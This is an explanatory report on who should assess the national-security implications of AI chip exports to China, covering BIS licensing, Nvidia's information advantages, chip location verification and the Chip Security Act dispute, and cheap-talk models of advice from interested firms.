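# Who should assess the national-security implications of AI hardware: advisory boards, task forces and the knowledge gap between chip makers and governments

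## AI chips, export controls and the questions an assessment must answer

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running artificial-intelligence models, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. It can do many thousands of these calculations at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few. Fast memory and fast links to neighbouring chips matter almost as much as arithmetic speed, since developers train large models on thousands of chips working together. The American company Nvidia designs the most widely used AI chips, such as the H100 of 2022 and the later H200, and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) is its main American rival.

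An export control is a legal rule that certain goods, software or knowledge may leave a country only with a government licence, or not at all. The United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls on civilian goods with military uses, issued the restrictions. Its officials have to judge what others could do with a chip. The companies that design, sell and operate the chips have much of the knowledge officials need, but they also stand to gain or lose a great deal of money from the decision. Governments have tried to address this problem with advisory boards, temporary task forces, standing committees, experts of their own, compulsory reports and independent laboratories.

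A chip that can train a medical model can also serve a weapons programme. *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives the example of using AI to model nuclear explosions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also feared that China would use advanced chips to modernise its forces and to spy. Other advocates of controls make a broader case that does not depend on any particular weapon. In *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to a Senate committee, Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, argued that AI will drive both economic growth and military power, and that computing power is the ingredient China most lacks. Nvidia and AMD have lobbied for the opposite view, that selling to China helps American security. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, took a middle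 position in the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), arguing that sales of Nvidia's H200 chip under controlled conditions would strengthen American technology. All of them appeal to national security, and much of their disagreement is about facts.

### From application to licence

A company's application to sell H200s to a Chinese internet firm such as Tencent names the buyer and the buyer's owners, describes the chips, gives quantities and prices, and explains the intended use, usually with contracts and data sheets attached, according to the National Law Review. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January, also requires anyone selling this class of chip to China to report how many it has shipped to American customers. The seller must show that the export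 will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve them. The computing power it sends to China may not exceed half of what it has sold in the United States in the same product. It must also describe how the buyer guards the building and screens its own customers, and list any remote users of the chips in China and seven other places. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment. Apart from the laboratory's measurements, nearly all of this information comes from the seller or the buyer.

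BIS has nine days to check the application and pass it to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, which have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or refusal. An agency that wants refusal must cite a legal ground, and BIS treats silence as no objection. If the agencies disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee, whose chair, a Commerce civil servant, has 14 days to decide. A dissenting agency then has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where political appointees vote within 11 days. An agency that still disagrees has five days to appeal to the Export Administration Review Board, chaired by the Commerce Secretary, which also has 11 days to decide. After that, an agency has five days to appeal to the President. These stages add up to the 90-day limit set by BIS's *Part 750*. But the clock stops while BIS waits for the applicant's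 answers or checks the buyer abroad, and Nvidia has said that its China applications took more than half a year. A company facing refusal receives the reasons, as far as secrecy permits, and has 20 days to respond before any formal appeal.

Few cases are escalated. Mi-Yong Kim, who chaired the Operating Committee from 2015 to 2021, wrote in Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee* that about 1 per cent of applications traditionally reached it, and that 5 to 10 per cent of its decisions went further. BIS handled nearly 38,000 applications in fiscal 2023, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, so those rates would mean about 380 disputes a year before the committee and perhaps 20 to 40 appeals beyond it. Chips do not fit this pattern well, because disputes between agencies overwhelmed the committee after BIS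 tightened its chip rules in October 2023, a senior BIS official said in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Fixing Chip Licensing Delays, Not Approving ‘Many’ Huawei Applications, Official Says* (2024). Applications can also be refused outside the formal process. People familiar with the bureau told Bloomberg, in a report carried by Transport Topics, that Kessler insisted on being able to veto nearly every licence himself.

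The reviewing agencies do not all see the same information. In GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), Defense and Energy officials complained that BIS kept its background reports on foreign buyers on a classified site that few of their staff could open. Energy's reviewers sometimes did not know that a report existed. Agencies had at times recommended refusal only to move a case into the dispute stage, where everyone sees more information. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation to give the reviewers access to all the relevant information, but the episode shows why the government should not be treated as a single party in its dealings with chip makers.

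The licensing results for the chips at issue in 2026 are unusually public because in November the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a power under the export-control statute to release records that BIS normally keeps confidential. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Eastland and Ford reported in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that BIS approved Tencent's full request for 150,000 chips and 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 requested by Alibaba, the retailer and cloud company. Approved chips were not necessarily delivered. In July Kessler told Congress that very few H200s had shipped, the South China Morning Post reported, and by late November Nvidia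 had stopped sending them to China.

### How a rule differs from a licence

A licence permits one transaction, involving specified goods, a specified buyer and a specified use. A rule is general law, which BIS publishes in the government's gazette, the *Federal Register*. It sets out which goods need a licence, for which destinations, and how officials should treat applications. The January 2026 rule moved some applications from a presumption of denial, under which officials refuse unless the applicant persuades them otherwise, to case-by-case review, but it did not itself authorise any exports. The change applied to chips that scored below 21,000 on the legal measure of computing power and had a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

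GAO found that six departments besides Commerce reviewed the drafts of the 2022 and 2023 chip rules, whereas only three normally review a licence application. BIS also consulted one of its standing industry committees. The public could comment only once the rules were in force, because BIS feared that buyers would stockpile chips during a comment period. Companies complained that BIS had not consulted them enough. The law exempted the January 2026 rule from public comment.

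A mistake in a rule also affects more cases than a mistake about one buyer, which only gives that buyer chips it should not have or denies it chips it could safely have had. If officials misjudge a class of chip, every application in that class starts from a wrong assumption, and the licensing staff cannot easily correct it. Kim recalled a saying among export-control officials that an agency unhappy with an outcome should get the regulation changed rather than bend the individual case.

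### Five questions and the people who can answer them

Either kind of decision depends on five questions: what the chip can do, which military or intelligence uses require it, whether the buyer could get a substitute abroad, whether anyone can enforce the restriction, and what the restriction costs.

The chip maker knows best what its product can do. It has the design, the test results and the plans for the next generation. For an H200 application, it must give BIS figures for computing power, memory speed, memory size, the speed of links to other chips and peak power. The independent laboratory checks all of these except peak power. The figures describe a single chip, but the performance of ten thousand chips together on a real training run depends on software, networking and cooling. The people with experience of running such systems work for AI developers and cloud operators, the companies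 that rent out computing power. Judging a chip by a single figure can also mislead. Nvidia designed its H20 for the Chinese market under the earlier limits, and Feith points out that its enhanced memory speed made it useful for running AI models at scale.

A chip maker is in a poor position to know which military uses need its chips. The armed forces know what their own systems run on, the Energy Department has the nuclear expertise, and intelligence agencies know something of what foreign militaries buy and build. Need is hard to judge because a weapons laboratory that could run the same calculation more slowly on older chips gains less from new ones than a list of possible uses would suggest. GAO did not measure that difference in its nuclear example. The buyer's identity matters too. The Pentagon had put Tencent on its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025, more than a year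 before the approvals came to light, though being on that list does not itself bar exports. Much of the evidence on these questions is secret. Intelligence officials may attend the Operating Committee, but they do not vote or make recommendations there.

Foreign availability, meaning whether a buyer could get a comparable product from a country that does not restrict it, can undo the case for a control. Kim argued that if the buyer can, refusing the sale hurts the American seller and helps its competitor without depriving the buyer of anything. For AI chips, the most important competitor is Huawei, the Chinese electronics company. Feith cited estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that Huawei would produce only 1 to 2 per cent as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. He advocates tighter controls, and the figures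 rest on public roadmaps and outside estimates. But they usefully separate quality from quantity, since a buyer can make up for weaker chips by linking more of them together if it can get enough chips and electricity. Huawei knows its own output, and intelligence agencies may know part of it. Nvidia's sales staff hear what their customers are thinking of buying instead, but they have a commercial reason to make Huawei sound strong.

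Evidence on enforcement is scattered among server makers, distributors, data-centre operators, customs officers and BIS's own agents. One analysis that Feith cited put the number of chips smuggled into China through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million, counted in H100 equivalents. The width of that range shows how little anyone knows. Chinese companies can also use chips without importing them, by renting them over the internet from a data centre in Malaysia, for example. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains a rule that addresses this. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to supply any data centre, anywhere, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The exporter must obtain information from the operator about how it screens its customers and who owns them. If the operator will not supply it, the law presumes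 that the exporter knew of the forbidden use.

Economists should assess the costs of export controls, but they would need company accounts to do so. Firms told GAO that they had lost sales, hired lawyers to interpret the rules, and seen foreign manufacturers replace American parts, which could eventually leave less money for research. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October 2026, about 2.2 per cent of its data-centre revenue. That figure does not show how much American controls cost Nvidia, because the Chinese government was holding back purchases too. Economists would also need to see the order book, because when chips are scarce, one that does not go to China may go to an American customer instead, and the seller then loses little.

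So the facts are spread across at least five groups of people, some of whom cannot legally share their files with each other. An assessor also cannot score the questions separately and add up the results, because restricting a chip with serious military uses achieves little if the buyer can get an equivalent chip elsewhere or the same one from a smuggler.

### Assessing, advising and deciding

Assessing means finding facts, advising means recommending a course of action, and deciding means choosing one and answering for it. An assessor can establish that an H200 falls below the limits in the January rule. An adviser can recommend that Commerce let a particular buyer have 75,000 of them, on conditions. Granting the licence is a decision that no measurement can settle, because someone has to judge how much Chinese military gain is tolerable for a given amount of American revenue or influence.

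In practice the three overlap. Defense officials examine an application, recommend an outcome, and vote if a dispute is escalated far enough. President Trump announced in December 2025 that H200 sales could go ahead, and BIS published the conditions five weeks later. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubted that Commerce had carried out any serious security review before approving the licences. Nvidia pointed to the long review and the strict conditions. Outsiders have no good way to settle this, because the reasoning behind the approvals is not public. Officials may have had the facts wrong, or they may have had them right and weighed them differently from McGuire.

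The candidates for the assessor's role differ in who does the work and which facts they start with.

| Candidate | What it is | Facts closest to hand |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Science Board | The Pentagon's board of outside scientists and engineers, since 2026 part of the Science, Technology and Innovation Board | Military uses |
| Task force or commissioned study | A temporary group or contractor with one written question to answer | Depends on the members |
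| Technical advisory committee | A standing committee of industry and government members that advises BIS | Chip performance, foreign rivals |
| Government experts | Engineers and analysts on the public payroll | Intelligence, licence records |
| Compulsory reporting | A legal duty on companies to hand over data | Sales, customers, locations |
| Independent testing | A laboratory with no stake in the sale | Measured performance |
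| Direct contact | Meetings and calls between companies and officials | The company's products and markets |
| Permanent assessment body | A new office that could combine several of these | Depends on the design |

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers only some of these arrangements. With some exceptions, it applies when a federal agency sets up or uses a group with outside members to get the group's collective advice. The agency must then give the group a charter, balance its membership among points of view, assign a federal official to attend its meetings, and hold those meetings in public unless a legal exception applies, for example for classified material or trade secrets. Such a group normally only advises. BIS's technical advisory committees are groups of this kind, and its *Technical Advisory Committees (TAC)* now lists two. The act does not cover a panel made up entirely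 of federal employees, or a chief executive who calls a cabinet secretary to give his own company's view.

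## What chip makers know that officials do not

BIS learns from an H200 application how fast the chip is, how much memory it has and who has ordered it. The application leaves out much that the seller knows or could find out: what else engineers could make the chip do, what the company will sell next, how cheaply it could add a safeguard, where the chips go after the first sale, and what terms Chinese buyers would accept. The company withholds some of this as ordinary commercial secrecy and some because a frank answer could lead to a new rule.

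### Designs and safeguards

Outsiders who want to know what a chip can do beyond its headline figures rely mostly on documents that its maker has chosen to publish. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that supports export controls, drew on published descriptions of a security processor inside Nvidia's chips. IAPS inferred from them that a software update would probably let the chips prove roughly where they are. It could say only that AMD's chips were likely to have a similar processor, whereas AMD's own engineers would have known whether they did.

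Unreleased products are harder still to assess. In September 2025, Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* relied only on rumours to describe the B30A, an Nvidia chip with about half the performance of the company's flagship. A major change to a chip's architecture takes two to three years, so the designer knows a product's main features long before officials can test it. Publishing the plans early would help rivals and might persuade customers to wait. But officials who set a performance limit without seeing the plans may set it just above a chip that is already in development.

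Chip makers have the strongest reason to be cautious when discussing safeguards. If a company says a safeguard is easy to add, Congress may require it, whereas few people in government can check a claim that it is hard. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reported that the National Security Council had lost much of its technical expertise and that specialists were leaving the Commerce Department. A former official compared the situation to trying to build a nonproliferation regime with no physicists.

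Pay is probably part of the reason, though it is harder to document. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need ten more employees to carry out a chip-tracking law, at an average cost of $240,000 a year each. Hindustan Times' *He Was Jensen Huang’s ‘Pit Bull’ in D.C. Now He’s Playing Defense* reported that Nvidia paid its general counsel, Tim Teter, $14.3 million in its 2026 fiscal year. That is about six times the annual cost of all ten employees. Teter, a former engineer, is an extreme case, but he is also the person who argued Nvidia's side of technical questions in Washington.

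### Customers, resale and demand

A chip maker knows its direct customers well but knows much less about who owns its chips later. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, told Transformer that smuggling usually involves a shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country, which imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company then disappears. The manufacturer's sales records show a legal sale to a permitted destination.

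The records can be confusing, as in the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that American authorities are investigating over possible smuggling. Nvidia says that it stopped all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025. Yet Malaysian trade records show Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, worth about $787 million, that November, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by Freedom Bunker. Bloomberg also found that the Megaspeed sales Nvidia disclosed to the government fell about 50,000 chips short. Megaspeed says that it complies with export law. Nvidia may not have known about the November imports, which could have come through intermediaries it did not control. The 50,000-chip shortfall is harder to explain that way, because it concerns Nvidia's account of its own sales.

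A company can also have the relevant facts without making anyone responsible for passing them on. Four lawmakers questioned Nvidia's lawyer, Teter, under oath on 2 December 2026. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that Teter had in many cases given detailed accounts of customers and their ties to the Chinese government. But Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, concluded that Nvidia "had no real person in charge" of export compliance, according to Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026). Nvidia replied that it had a team working to keep its technology from bad actors. Customer lists are trade secrets, and sellers also have a legal incentive not to look closely into resale, because they may find a reason to stop selling.

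Nvidia has also had better access to Chinese buyers than the officials who regulate it. It consulted companies including Alibaba and ByteDance about the licence terms Washington was proposing for the H200, according to congressional disclosures reported by Reuters and summarised in *Nvidia Faces Intensified Congressional Scrutiny Over AI Chip Exports to China* (Seattle Chinese Times, 2026). It could therefore learn which conditions would put buyers off. It is unclear whether the Chinese companies' recommendations affected the final terms.

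Outside estimates of Chinese demand are a poor substitute for that kind of contact. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* put rented foreign computing at two-fifths of China's AI computing power. According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, the research group Epoch AI estimated that smuggled chips make up about a third of that power and possibly most of it. If both estimates use the same total and "most" is right, less than a tenth is left for Huawei's chips and all legal imports combined, which is hard to believe. The two estimates probably count different things. Neither is much help to an official trying to judge how badly Chinese firms want H200s.

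### What officials know and companies do not

Chip makers can also lack information that officials have. Commerce Department investigators began examining Megaspeed in 2024, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). In May 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. At about that time, officials were considering whether to blacklist Megaspeed.

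Secrecy only partly excuses Huang's statement. Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren argued in a March 2026 letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee, that press reports available at the time contradicted it. Singapore was already investigating diversion, and Malaysia's imports of graphics processors had risen by more than 3,000 per cent in a year. Nvidia replied in Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports* that strict compliance was a top priority and that it gave no service or support to diverted systems. Nvidia could have read the press reports but not the investigators' files, and Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, told Reuters in May 2025 that some credible reports of smuggling had never become public.

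Officials have good reasons for keeping such files closed. If investigators tell a supplier that they suspect its customer, the customer may find out. Some Justice Department officials feared that contact between Nvidia and Commerce had tainted the Megaspeed case. Intelligence agencies that name a military buyer may reveal how they identified it. Licences are also confidential. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia's H200 License Stirs Security Concern Among Top Democrats* (2026) reported that when Warren and Meeks read the first H200 licence in March 2026, they warned of risks to national security but could not describe what they had seen.

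Military users are especially hard for a seller to spot. C4ADS, a research organisation funded mostly by the American government, found Chinese universities and institutes buying Nvidia chips inside large contracts that covered many suppliers' goods. Small regional firms handled the purchases, and some of the final buyers had ties to China's defence and intelligence sectors, Tom's Hardware reported. C4ADS traced just 56 chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026, because it counted only those that the records named explicitly. Nvidia would see at most the name of a small firm, and an intelligence agency might know whose laboratory the chips ended up in, but neither could easily work out the whole chain alone.

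### How a chip can show where it is

The longest dispute over hidden knowledge concerns location verification, a technical or physical check that an exported chip is where its licence says it should be. Satellite positioning is poorly suited to this because its signals do not reliably reach inside data centres and can be faked. IAPS cites researchers who faked them for about $200. Most proposals measure delay instead.

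A server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge over the internet. The chip replies using a secret key stored in its hardware, which shows that this particular chip answered, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If T is the one-way travel time in milliseconds, the chip's greatest possible distance from the server in kilometres is

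D = 200 × T

IAPS worked through an example with real network times. A Japanese company buys some chips, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. If the chips are in Tokyo, the signal takes 4.665 milliseconds each way, so they are at most 933 kilometres from Osaka and cannot be in China. If the company has resold them to a buyer in Shanghai, the signal takes 24.24 milliseconds and the limit rises to 4,848 kilometres. The owner can then no longer show that the chips are in Japan, which gives an inspector a reason to ask, although the result does not prove that they are in China.

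A smuggler has to speed up the chip's reply, because slowing it only makes the chip look farther away. A private fibre line, which IAPS priced at $100 to $1,500 a mile per month, avoids many of the detours that internet traffic takes. But even on a perfectly straight fibre from Shanghai to Osaka, about 1,360 kilometres, a signal would take nearly 7 milliseconds, too long for the chip to pass as being in Tokyo. Radio and laser signals travel about 50% faster than light in fibre and could in theory cover the distance in about 4.5 milliseconds, although switching between fibre and radio adds delay that might rule this out.

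Regulators could guard against radio links by assuming the higher speed, but this would make it harder for honest owners to show that their chips are where they should be. The limit for the Tokyo chip would grow to about 1,400 kilometres, which would include Shanghai. Based on its own trials, IAPS thought that checks using this assumption might fail to clear more than half of the correctly located chips. Regulators can fix this by putting landmarks close to the chips, which in East Asia means roughly one for each big city.

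A determined smuggler could instead try to extract the key from the hardware. If he succeeds, a machine in Kuala Lumpur can respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising each processor by the peculiarities of its own hardware, and their method re-identified up to 100 per cent of processors in small-scale tests. Delay checks also reveal little about chips that are still in transit or in a warehouse, as Avellar (2026) points out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*.

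Cost estimates vary, but all are low. IAPS estimated in 2024 that a system of several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. A later IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, was $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each. Even the top of that range is under 2 per cent of the value of Megaspeed's November 2025 imports. These figures cover only the server network, not the sales a company might lose if foreign customers disliked the idea.

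Physical inspection is the main alternative to delay checks. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared the two in September 2026, found delay checks more cost-effective, and recommended using them with a small number of inspections. This makes sense because inspectors can use slow replies to decide where to look, and a visit can resolve what the timing leaves uncertain. Avellar reached a similar view. Inspections work but take a lot of labour, and video tours are cheaper but easier to stage.

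### The argument over feasibility, 2025 to 2026

Foster, who worked as a particle physicist and designed computer chips before entering Congress, said in May 2025 that the technology to track chips was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. Independent technical experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May, and Foster and three colleagues from both parties introduced a House version on 15 May, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025).

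The bill would require chip makers to build in security mechanisms before export. Certificates, regular check-ins with a server and authentication software could all qualify, and exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Companies would have 180 days to comply. Foster had also wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, but the bill did not go that far. It explicitly does not require a "kill switch", a means of disabling a chip remotely, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page supporting the bill.

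Nvidia told congressional staff during 2025 that it could not do what the bill asked, former staffers told Semafor. The company reportedly said that locating its chips would take entirely new technology and that smugglers could easily fool it. Its lobbyists warned that tracking would open the chips to cyberattack. Freedom Bunker relayed one former staffer's statement that the committee had spent six months countering what Nvidia had told other offices. Others thought the company was counting on most aides lacking the technical background to challenge its claims.

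Trade associations were more cautious. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), to which Nvidia belongs, and the technology lobby TechNet asked the House committee for a full review of technical feasibility before it legislated. In its AI Action Plan, published the same month, the White House told the government to explore location features.

On 31 July, China's internet regulator called Nvidia to a meeting about the H20. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a news report of the regulator's allegation that American AI experts had shown Nvidia could track its chips and switch them off remotely. According to Fortune (2025), the regulator also cited American lawmakers' call for tracking on exported chips. Nvidia denied that its products contained backdoors, which are hidden ways around a chip's security.

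Chinese officials faced much the same problem as congressional aides. They had to judge a complicated device whose maker knew far more about it than they did, and they had reasons to doubt what the maker told them. For evidence, they turned to Americans who said that tracking was possible, as the bill's supporters in Washington were also arguing. They also treated locating a chip and disabling it as a single threat. Foster's original plan gave them some reason to confuse the two, although software can locate a chip without being able to disable it. This confusion made it harder for Nvidia to be candid, because anything reassuring it told Congress about tracking could alarm its customers in China.

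On 5 August a senior American official said that the government was discussing possible software or physical changes to chips, as Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reported. Nvidia's chief security officer argued in a blog post that month that backdoors and kill switches "would be a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Reuters took the post as an appeal against location verification. The bill required neither backdoors nor kill switches, but Nvidia's commercial worry that foreign customers might stop trusting its chips applied to location verification too.

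Four months later, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location software and had been demonstrating it privately. The software is optional and customers install it themselves, according to the account in The Standard. It uses the chips' existing security features and measures the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, the method IAPS had described. An Nvidia official said that the software would come first to Blackwell chips, which have better features for verifying a chip's identity than earlier generations, and that the company was looking at options for earlier chips too. Software experts told Reuters that Nvidia could add location checks without weakening its products' security.

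The SIA nevertheless hardened its position. On 3 March 2026, it said it could not support blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms", and that rushing into costly requirements could undermine global trust in American chips (SIA, 2026). On 26 March, the House committee approved a version of the bill that CBO said might be satisfied by location trackers, on-site audits or legal attestations. The bill would also require BIS to report to Congress on how well the mechanisms worked. CBO estimated that it would cost the government $12 million through 2031.

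Nvidia launched its software in May 2026 under the name Fleet Intelligence. When MIT Technology Review asked in early October about using it against smuggling, the company did not answer directly. It said the authorities and the press had found only insignificant diversion compared with the computing power China already has. Later that month a security firm, Lava, found 32 of Nvidia's advanced B300 chips on internet addresses that appeared to be in China, though it cautioned that such addresses can mislead. Nvidia replied that diversion in recent court cases came to "less than one half of one percent", according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). Court cases include only smugglers who were caught, so the figure is closer to a minimum than an estimate of all diversion.

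In November Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had readily agreed in private technical discussions that they could do what the bill required, but had never put it in writing. Nvidia did not confirm this, and Foster said he had not asked why the company did not adopt tracking voluntarily, according to Infobae.

On 30 November Nvidia said it would require certain overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI to use Fleet Intelligence, so that the Commerce Department could audit which chips they had and where. The company will also check customers' sites after delivery. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 processors. By comparison, BIS had approved 150,000 chips for Tencent alone. In early December, The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional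 push to curb China's access to AI chips* reported that several lawmakers still wanted to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill.

### Which statements conflict

The claim that tracking would take entirely new technology is very hard to reconcile with software that Nvidia was demonstrating before the end of the same year, which used features its chips already had. One former staffer accused the company of lying. But the evidence for what Nvidia said is the memory of unnamed people, who may have simplified a narrower claim, such as that no tracking method could withstand a determined smuggler or that older chips would need new hardware. Foster's account makes that explanation less likely, although it too rests on memory. If both accounts are accurate, Nvidia told Foster, a physicist, that it could meet the bill's requirements, but told aides without technical training that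 it could not.

Even IAPS, which wants chip makers to adopt location checks, agrees that smugglers and other capable opponents could sometimes fool them. It compares the checks to a spam filter, which is worth having even though some spam gets through. Nvidia's security argument also has some merit, because software that reports on chips gives attackers one more target. Lava found the B300s through an Nvidia monitoring tool that some operators had left open to the internet. The exposed tool revealed chip models and unique device identifiers, and a flaw in it let attackers crash the monitoring. That was a failure of a different product, and careful operators can avoid it.

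The SIA's description of the method as "untested" is partly defensible. The method had been tried by March 2026, since researchers had demonstrated delay checks on H100s before Nvidia built its own software, but not on hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners were attempting to cheat. The SIA also speaks for many companies, and a method that works on Nvidia's newest chips may not work on a competitor's. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* found that no single approach suits every type of chip. Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* goes further, arguing that the bill does not fit how companies build, deploy and move chips.

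The argument over the 180-day deadline depended on whether tracking Nvidia's chips required new circuits. Critics called the deadline unrealistic because redesigning a chip takes years. But James Petrie, a computer security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, told Transformer that Nvidia's documents show the necessary key is already inside its processors. If so, adding tracking is mostly a software job, which IAPS thought could take as little as six months. An engineer with access to the designs could have told Congress in 2025 which side was right.

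Fleet Intelligence does not settle whether tracking catches smugglers. The customers who installed it while it was optional believed they had nothing to hide, and a smuggler would leave it off. If the tool is compulsory, a chip that fails to report attracts attention, provided that someone keeps a register of which chips should be reporting. But chips can also fail to report for innocent reasons, such as a broken connection or a data centre that keeps its machines off the internet. The system's usefulness depends heavily on how often legitimately owned chips fail the check, and Nvidia is now collecting the best evidence on that on its servers.

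## When advice from an interested expert can be believed

If Congress had asked an Nvidia engineer in 2025 whether the company could track its chips, members would still have had to decide whether to believe the answer. Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the hearer cannot check it. In theory, officials can believe some cheap talk even from a company with billions of dollars at stake, and how much they can believe depends on how closely the company's interests match theirs.

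### Why only vague advice is credible

The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). As an example, an official has to set a performance limit for exported chips. The highest safe limit is a number θ (theta) between 0 and 1. The official thinks every value is equally likely, but a chip maker knows the true one. The official wants to set the limit at θ, while the chip maker wants it higher, at θ + b. The bias b measures the conflict of interest, and both sides know its size. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the limit the official sets and the limit that side wants. The chip maker sends a message, and the official then sets the limit but doesn't have to follow the advice.

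If b = 0.05 and the official believes any number the chip maker names, the chip maker will report a true value of 0.40 as 0.45. The official can anticipate this and subtract 0.05 from every report, but then the chip maker will say 0.50. The official will then have to subtract more, so no exact figure is credible.

The official can believe vaguer reports. Suppose the chip maker says only "low", "middle" or "high", where low means a value up to 0.13, middle means 0.13 to 0.47, and high means anything above 0.47. The official sets the limit at the midpoint of whichever band the chip maker names: 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. If the true value is 0.40, the chip maker would like a limit of 0.45. An honest "middle" produces a limit of 0.30, which is 0.15 too low, while "high" produces 0.73, which is 0.28 too high. The chip maker therefore tells the truth, because even the smallest exaggeration available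 would put the limit further from the one it wants.

The boundaries have to fall in particular places. If the true value lies exactly on a boundary, the chip maker must find the two neighbouring messages equally good, or it would shade its report across the line. At the upper boundary its preferred limit is about 0.52, which is 0.22 away from both 0.30 and 0.73. In general, if the band below a boundary has width w and the band above it has width v, their midpoints lie w/2 below the boundary and v/2 above it. The chip maker's preferred limit is b above the boundary, and it falls halfway between those midpoints only if v = w + 4b. Each band is therefore wider than the one below it by 4b. If w is the width of the lowest band, the widths of N bands add up to 1 when

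Nw + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

The lowest band has a positive width only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1

With b = 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the official can get at most three. From bottom to top, the bands are 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53 wide. The advice is least precise at the top of the range because the chip maker is tempted to exaggerate.

Three messages is also the best case. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, notes that every game of this kind also has a "babbling" outcome, in which the official ignores all advice and the adviser therefore has no reason to say anything meaningful. This can happen even when the two want exactly the same thing. Crawford and Sobel showed that, under some further assumptions, both sides prefer the outcome with the most messages before the adviser learns the facts. Kono and Kandori (2021), in a corrigendum, found mistakes in the original proof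 that such outcomes exist, but the theorem is correct.

### Listening, delegating or ignoring

An official who ignores the chip maker does best by setting the limit at 0.5, which gives an expected squared error of 1/12, or about 0.083. Listening to the three messages reduces this to about 0.016. If the official lets the chip maker set the limit, it is always 0.05 too high, so the squared error is only 0.0025.

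Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that this holds more widely. A decision-maker does better to hand the decision to a better-informed agent than to ask for advice, provided that the conflict of interest is not too large compared with the decision-maker's own uncertainty. In the chip example, some algebra shows why. The expected squared error with N messages is

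1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

When N is 2 or more, the second term alone is at least b², which is the official's entire loss from delegating. So whenever the chip maker's advice is at all informative, the official would do even better by letting the chip maker decide.

With b = 0.3, the advice conveys nothing, because two messages would require 2 × 2 × 1 × 0.3 to be less than 1, and it is 1.2. If the chip maker decides instead, and may choose a limit above 1, the error is 0.09, which is slightly worse than the error from ignoring its advice.

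The official can do better than all of these by letting the chip maker choose any limit up to a ceiling. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) describes such restricted delegation as the standard theory's way of using an agent's knowledge without giving up control. In this example the best ceiling is 1 − b, or 0.7 when b = 0.3.

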